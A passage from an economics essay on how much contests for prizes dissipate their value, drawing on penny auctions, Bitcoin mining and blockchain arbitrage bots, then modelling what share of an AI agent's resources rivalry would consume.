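If an item is worth $300, each bid costs 75 cents and the price does not rise, then h, the chance that any given bid is the last, is 0.25%. The auction therefore lasts about 400 bids on average, and the fees add up to the item's value. The number of bidders makes no difference, because each one bids less often when there are more of them.

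As in other wars of attrition, the totals vary widely. In this example the seller would lose money in about 63% of auctions and make up for it in a few very long ones. The auction also has equilibria in which it ends with no bids or after a single bid, because each player expects a rival to respond to any bid they make.

#### What they did spend

Augenblick (2016), in *The Sunk-Cost Fallacy in Penny Auctions*, tested these predictions with records of more than 166,000 Swoopo auctions. The records showed how much each auction brought in, so only the value of the prize needed estimating. For this Augenblick used the price of the same item at Amazon, which was available for 60% of the auctions, and Swoopo's own stated value for the rest. Adding 100% to the average profit margins gives these dissipation rates:

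| Prize | Number of auctions | Average value | Average dissipation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer goods | 147,589 | $360 | 133% |
| Packs of bids for later auctions | 16,603 | $182 | 299% |
| Cash | 2,187 | $419 | 204% |
| All | 166,379 | $343 | 151% |

These averages weight cheap and expensive items equally. Dividing total revenue by total prize value gives a slightly lower rate of 146%. Swoopo still lost money on just over half of its auctions, so the high average comes from the profitable ones.

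The cash auctions are the clearest evidence because the prize has an indisputable value. For consumer goods, the true rate may be higher than 133%, because bidders may value an item at less than Amazon's price, and Swoopo's stated values tended to be higher than Amazon's prices. Cash auctions were rare, however, and may have attracted different bidders.

#### Why the bidding continued

Augenblick attributes much of the overbidding to the sunk-cost fallacy, the tendency to continue because of money already spent. In most of Swoopo's auctions, overbidding was small at first and grew as the auction continued. In the late stages, people paid 75 cents for a bid with an expected return of 18 to 24 cents. If people overbid only because they enjoyed winning, they would overbid by a similar amount throughout an auction.

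People who had placed only a few bids had more than a 10% chance of leaving after the next one, compared with less than 1% for people who had placed hundreds. This could be partly because the most determined bidders stay longest. Augenblick therefore compared the same people across auctions and found that doubling what someone had spent in an auction still lowered their chance of leaving by about two percentage points. Money spent in other recent auctions had almost no effect.

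A rough calculation suggests that each dollar a bidder had already spent affected them as much as adding slightly more than a dollar to the prize's value. But Augenblick could not assign sunk costs at random, so some other difference between auctions might contribute to the result. The estimates also allow for bidders liking risk and enjoying winning. In auctions where the price rose by only one cent per bid, people overbid from the start, which sunk costs alone can't explain.

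Experience reduced the losses. A new bidder could expect to lose 60 cents of every 75-cent fee, while people who had placed tens of thousands of bids made a small profit on average. Few users stayed that long. The average person in a sample of 129,000 placed 103 bids across seven or eight auctions. A seller can keep collecting more than its prizes are worth as long as new customers replace those who learn or leave. Swoopo went bankrupt in 2011, but activity across penny auction sites generally grew between 2008 and 2012.

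### Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin is a digital currency whose users share a public record of payments. Computers called miners compete to add the next group of payments, known as a block, to this record. They do this by guessing answers to a numerical puzzle, and the first to find a valid one receives new bitcoins and the users' fees. Every guess has the same tiny chance of success, so a miner's chance of winning equals its share of all the computing power. Mining therefore has a written rule that sets r at 1, which almost no political contest has.

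Bitcoin's software adjusts the difficulty of the puzzle about every two weeks to keep the average interval between blocks near ten minutes, so adding computing power speeds up block production only temporarily. A new miner's winnings therefore consist almost entirely of rewards that other miners would otherwise have won.

#### The free-entry condition

Anyone with suitable machines and electricity can join. In *Trust at Scale*, the economist Eric Budish uses a free-entry condition to determine how much mining takes place:

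N × c = P

Here N is the number of units of computing power, c is the cost of running one unit for the time between blocks, and P is the value of the reward for a block. As in Posner's account of monopoly, people join until the expected profit is zero, so dissipation should be close to 100%.

Miners with cheap electricity can keep some profit. Suppose a miner accounts for a share s of all computing power. In the equilibrium of a lottery contest, it spends a fraction 1 − s of its expected reward. A miner with a 10% share keeps a tenth of its reward, and one with a 1% share keeps a hundredth. Adding these up gives a dissipation rate of

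1 − (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

If one miner has a 10% share, nine have 5% each and forty-five have 1% each, the dissipation rate is 96%. Full dissipation is a good approximation unless a few owners control much of the computing power. Many miners join pools, which combine their power and divide the rewards so that each miner has a steadier income. A large pool does not necessarily mean a low dissipation rate, because its members still decide separately how many machines to run.

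#### How measured costs could differ

Miners' revenue is easy to calculate from the public record and the price of bitcoin. Since April 2024 each block has earned its miner 3.125 new bitcoins, or about 450 a day across all miners, plus fees. Costs are much less certain because miners use different machines and pay different prices for electricity.

The following example uses round numbers chosen for illustration. Suppose a bitcoin is worth $100,000, so that miners earn $45 million a day without fees. Their machines use 20 gigawatts of power at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, which costs $24 million a day. The machines cost $15 billion and last three years, adding $13.7 million a day. The dissipation rate is then 84%, but it changes considerably with the assumptions:

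| Change to the example | Dissipation rate |
|---|---|
| None | 84% |
| Leave out the cost of the machines | 53% |
| Machines last two years instead of three | 99% |
| Electricity costs 7 cents instead of 5 | 105% |
| Bitcoin falls to $80,000 | 105% |
| Bitcoin rises to $150,000 | 56% |

Dissipation can exceed 100% after a fall in price even if miners are rational, because once they have bought their machines, they lose less by running them than by switching them off, as long as the rewards cover the electricity. When the price rises, dissipation stays low until miners can obtain and install more machines. The free-entry condition should therefore hold best for the costs and rewards that miners expect over a machine's whole life, and a single day's figures may be far from satisfying it.

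Even full dissipation would not mean that all the spending was waste, because mining makes past payments expensive to alter, which benefits Bitcoin's users.

### Why the rates differ

The four cases give very different rates, and the evidence for them is not equally direct:

| Contest | Closest model | Dissipation rate | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cellular licences | Raffle with one ticket per person in each market | About 20% to 33% | Estimated spending and a rough estimate of value |
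| Lobbying | Lottery contest or all-pay auction, often between groups | Far below 100% | Reviews of several kinds of study, with no single reliable figure |
| Penny auctions | War of attrition | 151% | Seller's records and market prices |
| Bitcoin mining | Lottery contest with nearly free entry | Close to 100% over the life of a machine | Theoretical prediction |

Lobbying and mining differ mainly in who receives the reward. A miner keeps what its own machines earn, so it has reason to add machines until the last one barely covers its cost. A firm that lobbies for a tariff shares the benefit with its competitors and may have little influence on the decision. Opening lobbying to more firms might not raise dissipation if they all joined the same side and waited for others to pay.

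Almost anyone can compete in penny auctions and Bitcoin mining, but the losers behave differently. A miner whose costs stay above its revenue eventually has to switch off its machines. Most penny bidders lose amounts they can afford, and new bidders replace those who give up. Free entry brings spending down to the value of the prize only if people who lose money leave and their replacements have realistic expectations.

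The cellular lotteries also had open entry, yet applicants seem to have spent much less than the licences were worth. They had only a few years to apply, and the licences were a new kind of asset whose value was hard to predict. If the lotteries had continued for decades, more people would probably have learned that applying was profitable, and the dissipation rate would have risen.

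## Automated traders competing on blockchains

Some blockchains run programs as well as recording payments, and these programs include exchanges where people swap one digital currency for another. Each exchange sets its own prices, so a large purchase on one can push its price above the others'. Suppose a token costs $100 on one exchange and $101 on another. A trader who buys it on the first and sells it on the second keeps the difference, and the two trades push the prices back together. The first trader to do this takes the whole prize, and anyone who tries later gets nothing but still pays the network a fee for processing the attempt.

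Nearly all of these traders are automated programs, known as searchers. In a cyclic arbitrage, a searcher buys and sells within a single transaction and ends up with more of the token it started with. If no profit is available, the program stops before trading, so it can lose only the fee.

These contests provide some of the closest field evidence on software agents competing where losers pay. Blockchains publicly record failed transactions and their fees, whereas a lobbyist can hide a failed campaign. Most of the programs are narrow, however, and are not language models. *MEV and the Limits of Scaling* (2025), by Flashbots, which develops auction software for this kind of trading, describes a typical program. It sends a transaction, reads the prices on dozens of exchanges, trades if it finds a profit and otherwise stops. (MEV, or maximal extractable value, is profit that depends on the order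 of transactions.) The records therefore show how simple programs and their owners respond to costs, but a general-purpose AI agent might choose its bids differently.

### From public bidding wars to private auctions

On Ethereum, transactions used to wait in a public queue, and those offering higher fees went first. Two searchers going for the same price gap could therefore keep outbidding each other, and Philip Daian and colleagues documented these bidding wars in 2020. Both transactions were usually recorded on the blockchain. The first made the trade, while the second failed but was still charged for the computation it had used. The loser therefore had to pay, as in the dollar auction, though usually only part of its bid.

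Most of this bidding now takes place off the blockchain. *Blockspace Under Pressure* (Wang, Saraf and colleagues, 2026) explains that searchers send private bids to specialist firms that assemble blocks, and that these firms include the winner's transaction and drop most of the others. A dropped bid costs nothing, so the contest has become close to an ordinary sealed auction, though the winner may still spend most of its profit on its bid.

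Losers once again pay on newer networks such as Base, Optimism and Arbitrum, which process transactions more cheaply and periodically record summaries on Ethereum. These networks produce blocks every two seconds or faster and keep pending transactions private, so a searcher often cannot see a price gap in time to target it. *To Wait or To Probe* (Wu and Öz, 2026) compares searchers' options to those of two book dealers. A shop will soon receive a book that a collector wants, but it updates its website only every ten minutes. One dealer waits for the update and then offers a large tip to be served first. The other repeatedly asks the shop whether the book has arrived. Probing like the second dealer costs so little on these networks that many searchers do it constantly.

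### How much computation the attempts use

Solmaz, Heimbach and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic MEV in Ethereum Layer 2s*, identified the programs that carry out cyclic arbitrage and added up everything they did, including the attempts that found nothing:

| Network | Share of all computation, early 2025 | Attempts that led to a trade |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrum | 7% | 53% |
| Base | 51% | 6% |
| Optimism | 55% | 12% |
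| Ethereum | Very small | 96% |

Some programs on Base and Optimism sent the same instructions repeatedly, in one case more than 7 million times, which suggests they were not aiming at any particular opportunity. Arbitrum discouraged this in several ways. It processed transactions in order of arrival, so a searcher could not cheaply place an attempt at the end of a block to exploit price gaps left by earlier trades. Its minimum fee was also about 20 times the median price that arbitrage programs paid on Optimism.

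Other studies give lower shares. Wu and Öz found that failed attempts by arbitrage programs used 21% of Base's computation between June 2025 and February 2026, and successful ones used another 1%. Wang and colleagues instead count, each month, the largest programs that often check for opportunities but rarely trade. These include programs looking for loans to liquidate because the collateral is no longer sufficient. These programs' share of computation on Base peaked above 50% in early 2025 but was mostly below 10% from March to June 2026. Because both of these figures use the same definition, most of the difference between the studies probably comes from the periods they cover. Between early 2025 and March 2026, Base changed its auctions, reduced its capacity for a time and introduced a minimum fee.

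### A model in which profits fall to zero

Wang and colleagues calculate how many attempts searchers will make. Suppose a block contains price gaps worth r in total and S attempts to find them, all in random order. The first attempt after a gap opens captures it. A gap can fall in any of S + 1 places relative to the attempts, and it goes unclaimed only if it comes after the last one. The attempts therefore capture S/(S + 1) of the value on average, which is r/(S + 1) each. If an attempt uses s units of computation at a price of g per unit, it costs sg. Searchers keep adding attempts until the average gain equals the cost, so

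S = r/(sg) − 1

If the gaps are worth $1 and each attempt costs 1 cent, there will be 99 attempts, which together capture 99 cents on average and cost 99 cents. If the cost per attempt halves, the number of attempts rises to 199, and total spending hardly changes. Cheaper transactions therefore lead to far more computation without leaving searchers any better off.

This result assumes that the network has spare capacity. When blocks are full, the attempts compete with ordinary users' transactions for space and raise the price of space for everyone, until further attempts are no longer profitable. In the model, attempts also take a growing share of each additional unit of capacity.

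Wang and colleagues assume full dissipation, citing Posner as well as Hillman and Samet. They do not measure what searchers have left after paying for failed attempts, and they acknowledge that searchers with better equipment or strategies may keep some profit.

The assumption matters because a few operators may control most of the attempts. In the example above, a single operator controlling all of them would send only nine, spending 9 cents to capture 90. Two equal operators would send about 25 each and spend 50 cents in total, as in an ordinary lottery contest. Flashbots traced the profits of searchers on Base in early 2025 and found that two operators were responsible for over 80% of the wasted computation. If each had 40% of the attempts and many small rivals shared the rest, dissipation under the lottery model would be about 68%.

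But a small number of operators might still spend as much as the prize is worth if they can choose when their attempts run. Wang and colleagues describe a model by Mazorra, Schlegel and Mamageishvili in which a limited number of searchers compete by timing their attempts. Expected profits fall to zero in this model too, and in the $1 example the number of attempts would be between 99 and 100. This contest is closer to an all-pay auction than to a lottery, because a well-timed attempt can beat a rival outright.

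### Testing the effects of capacity and fees

Base raised its capacity in stages after an upgrade to Ethereum in March 2024 made transactions on these networks much cheaper. By June 2025, computation by speculative programs had grown 184-fold, compared with 11-fold for everything else. Across 912 days of data, Wang and colleagues found that 1% more capacity was associated with 1.64% more computation by these programs. Other conditions changed over the same period, so the figure may not reflect capacity alone. However, Base's capacity cut in June 2025 also suggests that capacity affects speculative computation. In the following 30 days, computation by speculative programs fell by 34% and other computation by 24%.

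The evidence on minimum fees is more mixed. Base introduced a minimum fee in December 2025 and raised it four times by late February. Computation by speculative programs fell by 40% after the introduction and 55% after the first increase, rose by 104% and 48% after the next two, and fell by 20% after the last. Wang and colleagues suggest that volatile prices may have created more opportunities in the middle of this period. Over the whole period, the programs' share of computation fell from 27% to about 10%.

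Arbitrum doubled its minimum fee in January 2026. If searchers were paying the minimum and nothing else changed, the model implies that their computation would roughly halve. It fell by 23% over 90 days, while other activity fell by 16%. Searchers' computation fell less than predicted partly because of three short-lived programs, which produced 45% of the speculative computation on Arbitrum in February.

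These tests support the prediction that operators make more attempts when capacity is cheap and plentiful, but they cannot show whether dissipation is full. Halving the cost of an attempt would double the number of attempts under full dissipation, but it would also do so in a lottery contest between two operators, where total spending stays at about half the prize whatever an attempt costs.

### Shorter auctions and lower bids

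A searcher on Base can also offer an extra fee to go earlier in the block. Until July 2025 Base in effect held one auction for position every two seconds. It then split each block into ten rounds, each lasting a fifth of a second. *Priority Gas Auction Cadence and Searcher Competition* (Anchuri, Felten and Mamageishvili, 2026) compared 3,032 searchers with 8,053 equally active accounts that were not competing for position. Between June and August 2025 the searchers' average extra fee per unit of computation fell by 59% relative to the other group's.

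The size of the effect is uncertain. Anchuri and colleagues identified searchers partly by their high bids and frequent failures over both months. When they used only the June data for this, the estimated fall was 64% as large. Even then, accounts chosen for unusually high bids in June might have bid less in August anyway. The comparison accounts also paid almost nothing, so they are a poor guide to how a market-wide percentage change would have affected searchers.

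Lower bids do not necessarily mean a lower dissipation rate, because the average prize probably shrank too. Prices drift apart less in a fifth of a second than in two seconds. Wu and Öz compared the four weeks before the change with four weeks after it and found that failed attempts by programs that search widely during a transaction rose slightly, from 68 million to 71 million. The number of these programs fell from 782 to 157, but each made over four times as many failed attempts per week.

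#### How much the losers pay

Anchuri and colleagues also matched failed transactions to the price gaps they were probably aiming at. For gaps where at least one rival failed, the losers paid 11% of all extra fees, and the median loser paid 15% as much as the winner. The contest is therefore between an ordinary sealed auction and an all-pay auction, but much closer to the sealed auction.

Their model covers this whole range. Suppose two bidders' private values are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100, both bids arrive in time, and the loser pays a fraction c of its bid. On a scale from 0 to 1, a bidder with value v offers

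b(v) = (v²/2) / (c + (1 − c)v)

A bidder with a value of 80 bids 40 if losers pay nothing, 39 if they pay 15% of their bids and 32 if they pay in full. Average total spending is 33 in all three cases, so charging losers changes who pays but not average dissipation.

About 80% of the time, only one of the searchers in the study went after a given gap within a two-second block. These lone searchers still paid an extra fee, perhaps because they could not know in advance that they would be alone. That fee was nearly the same before and after the change, and most of the fall came from contested opportunities. Shortening rounds further may therefore save less. Anchuri and colleagues give two projections for cutting the round from 200 to 50 milliseconds, a fall of under 10% and a fall of 68%, and regard both as rough bounds. This matters in practice for Arbitrum, whose members voted in September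 2026 to adopt similar auctions with adjustable rounds of 25 to 250 milliseconds.

### What a dissipation rate would require

To calculate a dissipation rate, we need the searchers' gains before fees and the cost of all their attempts. Wu and Öz provide the second part for Base from June 2025 to February 2026, in units of ether, Ethereum's currency:

| How the program searches | Successful trades | Average success rate | Cost per success, including failures |
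|---|---|---|---|
| Plans the trade in advance | 7.7 million | 43% | 0.000095 ether |
| Checks a few chosen exchanges, then trades | 8.8 million | 18% | 0.000045 ether |
| Searches widely during the transaction | 4.9 million | 5% | 0.000253 ether |

Together, the programs spent about 0.00011 ether per success, or roughly 2,400 ether in total. The dissipation rate was 55% if the average success brought in 0.0002 ether before fees, and 110% if it brought in 0.0001. Wu and Öz use the dollar volume of trades to indicate the value of opportunities, but profit can't be inferred from volume, since a $10,000 trade might earn a few cents or a hundred dollars.

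Wang and colleagues calculate daily arbitrage profits to study how they grow with trading volume. But they subtract only the fees of successful transactions, so a searcher could appear profitable in their data while losing money on failed ones.

An example from Flashbots shows how misleading that could be. One program on Base made 12 cents on a trade and paid 2 cents in fees for it, which looks like a dissipation rate of about 15%. But the same program made about 350 failed attempts for each success and used 132 million units of computation per success. At the median price that Solmaz and colleagues report for such programs in early 2025, that much computation would have cost more than a dollar. The program was either losing a lot of money or making far more than 12 cents on its average success, and we can't determine which from one trade.

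Even complete records of fees and gains would leave out what searchers spend on programmers and fast connections, so the true dissipation rate would be higher than one based on fees alone.

### Fees received and computation wasted

The fees searchers pay are a transfer to whoever runs the network. The waste is the computation, which every computer that keeps a full copy of the blockchain must repeat. The two can differ greatly. In early 2025, arbitrage programs accounted for 51% of the computation on Base but only 23% of the fees, and for 55% of the computation on Optimism but only 17% of the fees.

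The dissipation rate includes only what the rivals pay, so it can understate the waste when they impose costs on others. Suppose searchers pay 99 cents in fees for a prize of $1. If the computation costs 20 cents across all the machines, the waste is 20 cents and the other 79 cents are a transfer. If it costs $1.50, the waste exceeds the prize. Some of this cost falls on outside businesses. Etherscan, which provides searchable records of blockchain activity, withdrew free automated access to its Base data and cited the cost of handling so many transactions.

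A minimum fee reduces the network's wasted work much more than it reduces searchers' spending. In Wang and colleagues' model, if the cost of an attempt rises from 1 cent to 10, the number of attempts for a $1 prize falls from 99 to 9, but total spending falls only from 99 cents to 90. Searchers are no better off, while the network does a small fraction of the work for nearly the same income. However, ordinary users pay the higher fee too.

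Flashbots has proposed and is developing a different remedy. Searchers' programs would run on secure hardware that lets them see pending trades without leaking them or trading ahead of users. The searchers would then bid openly for the right to trade immediately after those trades. If this worked, they would no longer need to send hundreds of blind attempts. Competition could still take most of their profit, but through the winners' payments rather than wasted computation.

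Flashbots has an interest in presenting the problem as one its auction can solve. Its measurements are credible, since Solmaz and colleagues found a similar share of wasted computation using their own method, but the auction needs independent testing. The evidence on Arbitrum's sale of faster access is mixed. Wang and colleagues cite a study by Capponi and Zhu in which the sale reduced duplicate attempts. Wu and Öz, one of whom works at Flashbots, cite another study in which about 22% of the transactions that used the faster access still failed.

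## What share of an AI agent's resources contests would take

An AI agent pursuing almost any goal needs computing power, money or permission to act, and companies, people and other agents may want the same things. Whatever the agent spends on getting or keeping them is no longer available for its goal. The resource share is the fraction of the agent's resources spent this way, but few records contain enough information to calculate it. Blockchains, for example, record the fees that searchers pay but not what else their operators own.

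The percentages below are illustrative calculations from contest models, not published estimates for AI agents. Unless stated otherwise, they assume that rivals are equal, play equilibrium strategies, and can put unspent resources to good use.

### Competing for an outside prize

Suppose n agents each have resources W and compete for a prize V that none of them produced, such as a contract. Dividing each rival's equilibrium spending by W gives its resource share:

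- r(n − 1)V / (n²W) in a Tullock contest, provided that r is at most n/(n − 1)
- V / (nW) on average in an all-pay auction where all the rivals bid alike

The table shows the shares when the prize is worth exactly as much as each agent's resources, and how large the prize must be before every agent spends all it has:

| Rivals | Share in a lottery contest | Share in an all-pay auction | All is spent in a lottery when V reaches | All is spent in an all-pay auction when V reaches |
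|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 50% | 4W | 2W |
| 10 | 9% | 10% | 11.1W | 10W |

For a prize worth a tenth of an agent's resources, each share is a tenth as large as for a prize worth all of them. Shares from separate contests add up. An agent that enters 20 lottery contests a year, each against three rivals for a contract worth 2% of its annual resources, spends 0.375% of those resources on each contest and 7.5% in total.

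If two agents can each spend at most 100, the limit has no effect on a lottery contest until the prize is worth more than 400. In an all-pay auction, it changes individual bids once the prize is worth more than 100, though not yet the average bid. If the prize is worth 150, each agent bids its whole 100 two thirds of the time and otherwise picks an amount between 0 and 50, so the average bid is 75, or half the prize. Both agents always bid everything once the prize is worth 200. An agent that can borrow against the prize may spend more than it owns.

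A more valuable prize also attracts more rivals. Corchón calculates how many would enter, using Krueger's idea that people move between a contest and productive work until both yield the same, net of spending. If work yields 1 and a lottery contest offers a prize of 100, ten agents compete and spend 9 each. If the prize rises to 400, twenty compete and spend 19 each. Each agent's spending only about doubles because more rivals enter, whereas it would quadruple if the number of rivals were fixed.

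#### When the agent cannot do without the prize

The formulas assume that an agent can put its unspent resources to good use even if it loses. That may be false. An agent assigned to build a power station might need a permit that only one applicant can get, and without it the rest of the budget is useless to the agent. It then wants to maximise its chance of winning multiplied by what it would have left:

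p × (W − x)

In a Tullock contest between n such agents, each spends the share r(n − 1) / (n + r(n − 1)) of its resources. When r is 1, this is 33% with two rivals and 47% with ten. The share rises with the number of rivals here because an agent benefits from its savings only if it wins, which is less likely when there are more rivals.

If leftover budget is worth nothing, even to the winner, every agent spends all of it. An owner creates this incentive by giving an agent a fixed budget for one task and no credit for returning what is left. The owner's instructions about unspent money may therefore affect spending more than the contest's rules do.

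### Competing for what the agents produce

Agents may also compete for each other's output, which economists study with models of production and conflict. *The Macrotechnology of Conflict* (Hirshleifer, 2000) applies the same analysis to lawsuits, strikes and redistributive politics as well as to war and crime. According to Garfinkel and Skaperdas, in *Economics of Conflict*, conflict typically arises where property rights are unclear or poorly enforced. The insecure share, θ, measures this insecurity as the fraction of output that rivals can contest.

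Suppose each of n agents has resources R. It spends x on the contest and uses the rest to produce output of R − x. It keeps a fraction 1 − θ of its output for certain. The remaining fraction goes into a common pool, which the agents divide according to Tullock's rule, so contest spending both defends an agent's own output and takes that of others. Agent i ends up with

(1 − θ)(R − xᵢ) + pᵢ × θ × (total output of all agents)

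Now let all the agents spend the same amount x, and consider one that spends a unit more. Its share of the pool rises by r(n − 1)/(n²x), and the pool is worth θn(R − x), so it gains

θr(n − 1)(R − x) / (nx)

The extra unit costs it a unit of output. It would have kept 1 − θ of that unit outright and received one nth of the insecure part back from the pool, so the loss is

(1 − θ) + θ/n

In equilibrium the gain equals the loss. Setting them equal, multiplying by n and solving for x/R gives the resource share:

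θr(n − 1) / [n(1 − θ) + θ + θr(n − 1)]

When r is 1, the denominator reduces to n and the share is simply θ(n − 1)/n:

| Insecure share of output | Two agents | Ten agents |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 18% |
| 50% | 25% | 45% |
| 100% | 50% | 90% |

For example, if two agents have 100 each and half of their output is insecure, each spends 25 on the contest and produces 75 with the rest. Each keeps 37.5 of its own output and gets 37.5 from the pool of 75, for a total of 75. Without a contest, each would have 100. But an agent that cut its spending to 20 while the other stayed at 25 would end up with 74.4, and one that raised it to 30 would end up with 74.5.

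#### The insecure share as a ceiling

An agent can spend nothing on the contest, produce R and keep (1 − θ)R. In the equilibrium above it ends up with R − x, so taking part is worthwhile only if x/R is no greater than θ. This always holds when r is 1, but it can fail in more decisive contests, where r is higher. With ten agents, half of their output insecure (θ = 50%) and r = 2, the formula gives a share of 62%, so each agent would end up with 38 out of 100, when it could have had 50 by staying out. For ten agents and the same θ, the formula works only up to an r of about 1.22. For two agents, the limit is 3. There is no limit if all output is insecure, because an agent that stays out then ends up with nothing.

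Even where the formula fails, equal agents cannot spend more than θ of their resources on average in equilibrium, because together they end up with only what they produce, and none accepts less on average than it could keep by staying out of the contest. If the biggest spender took the entire pool, as in an all-pay auction, the average share spent on the contest would be exactly θ. The reasoning is the same as for a fixed prize.

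#### Hausken's model and rival teams

Hausken (2005), in *Production and conflict models versus rent-seeking models*, analyses agents who place their whole output in the pool. For a single group, Hausken's equations imply a fighting share of

r(n − 1) / [1 + r(n − 1)]

This is the general formula with θ set to 1. The share approaches 100% as either the number of agents or the decisiveness rises, but some production always remains, because without it there would be nothing to win.

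Hausken also considers agents who fight on two levels. Their group fights other groups for part of the total output, and the members then fight over what their group has won. For two groups of five with r = 1 on both levels, Hausken's equations imply that agents spend 94% of their resources on fighting, compared with 90% for ten separate agents. The extra four points come from settling one fight before the other, and would disappear if the agents chose both kinds of spending at the same time. In this model, putting AI agents into teams would therefore not reduce the share they spend on fighting unless the members agreed on how to divide the team's winnings.

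### Rich and poor agents

Agents with equal resources are a special case. In Hirshleifer's *The Paradox of Power* (1991), the side with fewer resources rationally spends a larger share of them on fighting, so it often improves its position relative to the richer side. The richer side improves its relative position only if the contest is decisive enough.

For example, suppose two agents have resources of 100 and 50, all output is insecure and r is 1. Each spends 37.5 on the contest, which is 37.5% of the richer agent's resources and 75% of the poorer one's. Together they produce 75 and split it equally. The poorer agent loses only half of any output it gives up, because the other half would have gone to its rival, and by spending on the contest it can win part of the richer agent's larger output. For the richer agent to end up with more than twice as much as the poorer one, r would have to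 exceed a threshold between 4 and 5.

Hirshleifer's model also allows the two sides' work to be complementary, so that each side's effort makes the other's more productive. Heley (2022) gives the production function in a coded version of the model, also called *The Paradox of Power*. When the sides are equal, complementary work doesn't change the share of resources they spend on fighting, which is still 50% when r is 1, because it raises the value of fighting and producing in the same proportion.

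With only part of output insecure, two agents in a lottery contest each spend θ/4 of their combined resources, as long as the poorer one can afford it. If θ is 20%, the shares are:

| Poorer agent's resources | Richer agent's resources | Poorer agent's share | Richer agent's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 10% | 10% |
| 50 | 100 | 15% | 7.5% |
| 100 | 900 | 50% | 5.6% |

In the last row, the poorer agent ends up with 130 instead of the 100 it would have if all output were secure, while the richer one ends up with 770 instead of 900. A poorer agent may therefore gain from weak property rights, an effect that doesn't appear when the agents are equal.

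These figures depend on a unit of spending being equally effective for both agents, but a large company may have better lawyers as well as more of them. In the pool, every agent can also take from every other, whereas an agent that obeys the law might spend only on defending what it has.

### Why more rivals raise one share and lower the other

When the number of rivals rises from two to ten, each agent spends a smaller share of its resources on a lottery contest for an outside prize (9%, down from 25%), but a larger share when agents fight over all of their output (90%, up from 50%). Hausken attributes the difference to the output a newcomer adds to the pool. An extra rival for an outside prize only reduces everyone's chance of winning it, because the prize stays the same size.

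If the outside prize grew in proportion to the number of agents, the share of its resources that each agent spends on the contest would also rise with that number. For a total prize of nθR, or θR per agent, the lottery contest formula would give a share of θ(n − 1)/n, the same as in the model of production and conflict.

This match is slightly surprising, because agents that fight produce less and so shrink the pool. But an agent that gives up a unit of output to fight loses less than a full unit, because the others would have taken part of it anyway. The larger the group, the larger that part. When r is 1, the two effects cancel.

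However, spending is higher relative to what is left to win in the contest over output. Two agents with 100 each and no secure output spend 100 in total and produce 100, so their spending equals the pool. In an ordinary lottery contest, they would spend half of the prize. *A comparison of rent-seeking models and economic models of conflict* (1997) likewise finds that conflict models tend to involve greater relative spending on redistribution than rent-seeking models, where the two can be compared.

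### Which inputs matter most

For an outside prize, the ratio of V to W affects the share most because it can vary so widely. A routine contract might be worth a thousandth of an agent's resources, while control of a new market might be worth several times what the agent owns. The share rises in proportion to this ratio until the budget runs out. By comparison, moving from two rivals to ten cuts the share in a lottery contest by a factor of less than three, and replacing the lottery with an all-pay auction at most doubles it.

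When agents contest output, the share of resources they spend on the contest depends most on θ, the share of output that is insecure. When r is 1, doubling θ doubles the resource share, while increasing the number of agents from two to any larger number less than doubles it. The resource share also rises with decisiveness, r. With two agents and half of output insecure, it is 14% when r is 0.5, 25% when r is 1 and 40% when r is 2.

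Reliable values of θ are hard to find. Krueger's estimates of rents, about 7% of national income in India and 15% of national product in Turkey, offer a rough guide for economies in which officials controlled many valuable permits. If these rents were everything that people could contest, equal agents would spend at most 7% and 15% of their resources on average. But Krueger's figures leave out taxes, theft and lawsuits.

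An AI agent's θ could be much lower or much higher, and could differ between its resources. The law protects money in the owner's bank account, but computing capacity that several agents share without an agreed allocation may have no protection. If an agent holds four fifths of its wealth in secure funds and the rest as a claim on such shared capacity, a θ of about 20% would be a reasonable starting point.

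Agents can also change θ. A better lock or a clearer contract reduces what others can contest, though these models leave out the resources needed to provide it. This protects output and also saves part of the contest spending. In the example of two agents with 100 each, cutting θ from 50% to 20% leaves each agent 15 better off.

### Ranges for four agents

Real agents would seldom be equal, rational and without agreements, so the next table gives three figures for each scenario, all for four agents and r = 1. The middle figure is the lottery equilibrium. The lower figure is half of that, which could happen if one agent had a clear advantage or the agents had partly agreed to hold back. The upper figure is 1.9 times the equilibrium, which is the ratio of observed to predicted spending in the median laboratory contest between four people.

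| What the agents compete for | Half of equilibrium | Equilibrium | With human overbidding |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outside prize worth 10% of an agent's resources | 0.9% | 1.9% | 3.6% |
| An outside prize worth as much as its resources | 9% | 19% | 36% |
| 5% of everyone's output | 1.9% | 3.8% | 7% |
| 20% of everyone's output | 7.5% | 15% | 29% |
| Half of everyone's output | 19% | 38% | 71% |
| All output | 38% | 75% | 100% |

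The differences between rows are larger than most of the differences within them, so finding out what an agent's rivals can contest is more useful than predicting exactly how they will bid.

The upper figures are the least certain, because they come from people competing for small fixed prizes, and researchers have barely measured how much language models spend in such contests. Spending at that level is also hard to sustain. Agents that spend 29% of their resources when only 20% of output is insecure do worse than if each had left that 20% undefended. Unless someone replaces their losses, they will have less to spend next time or will leave the contest.

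#### What agreements could save

Spending could fall below every figure in the table, to almost zero, if the rivals made an enforceable agreement before arming.

Rivals who negotiate under threat still spend resources on arms, since each has to arm to bargain well. Chang and Luo (2017), in *Endogenous Destruction in Conflict*, find conditions in which this leads rational rivals to prefer fighting to bargaining. Both fighting and armed bargaining leave the two sides together worse off than a peace in which neither arms.

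If the agents fight, the resource share leaves out whatever they destroy. *The Costs of Conflict* treats destruction as a separate cost, and notes that in Hirshleifer's models one side can take from another without a battle, so the only loss is the spending on arms. For example, two agents that spend 25 each and then destroy a tenth of the 150 they have produced end up with 67.5 each instead of 75. Their resource share is 25%, but they have lost 32.5% of what they could have had.

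### Hanson's argument about interstellar colonisation

So far the agents have valued what they keep, but in a long enough race, competition might select agents that value only staying ahead. The economist Robin Hanson makes this argument about space settlement in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), which describes colonists who send out small craft, or seeds. A seed that reaches an unclaimed star system builds a colony there, and the colony launches more seeds.

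Hanson assumes that nobody can enforce property rights in unclaimed star systems, so whoever arrives first gets them. Colonists differ in their aims, and each colony chooses its own strategy. The colonies that sacrifice everything else for speed reach the next systems first, and their descendants settle the frontier. If this continues long enough, the only colonists left at the frontier will be those that move at the highest average speed they can sustain.

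At such a frontier, on average only one of the seeds a colony launches survives to found another colony. Suppose a colony has the resources to launch a million seeds and ten of them would survive. A rival with the same resources could launch its seeds earlier or send them farther, lose more of them on the way and still replace itself. It would pull ahead, and others would have to copy it or fall behind. Colonies would keep speeding up until only one seed in a million survived.

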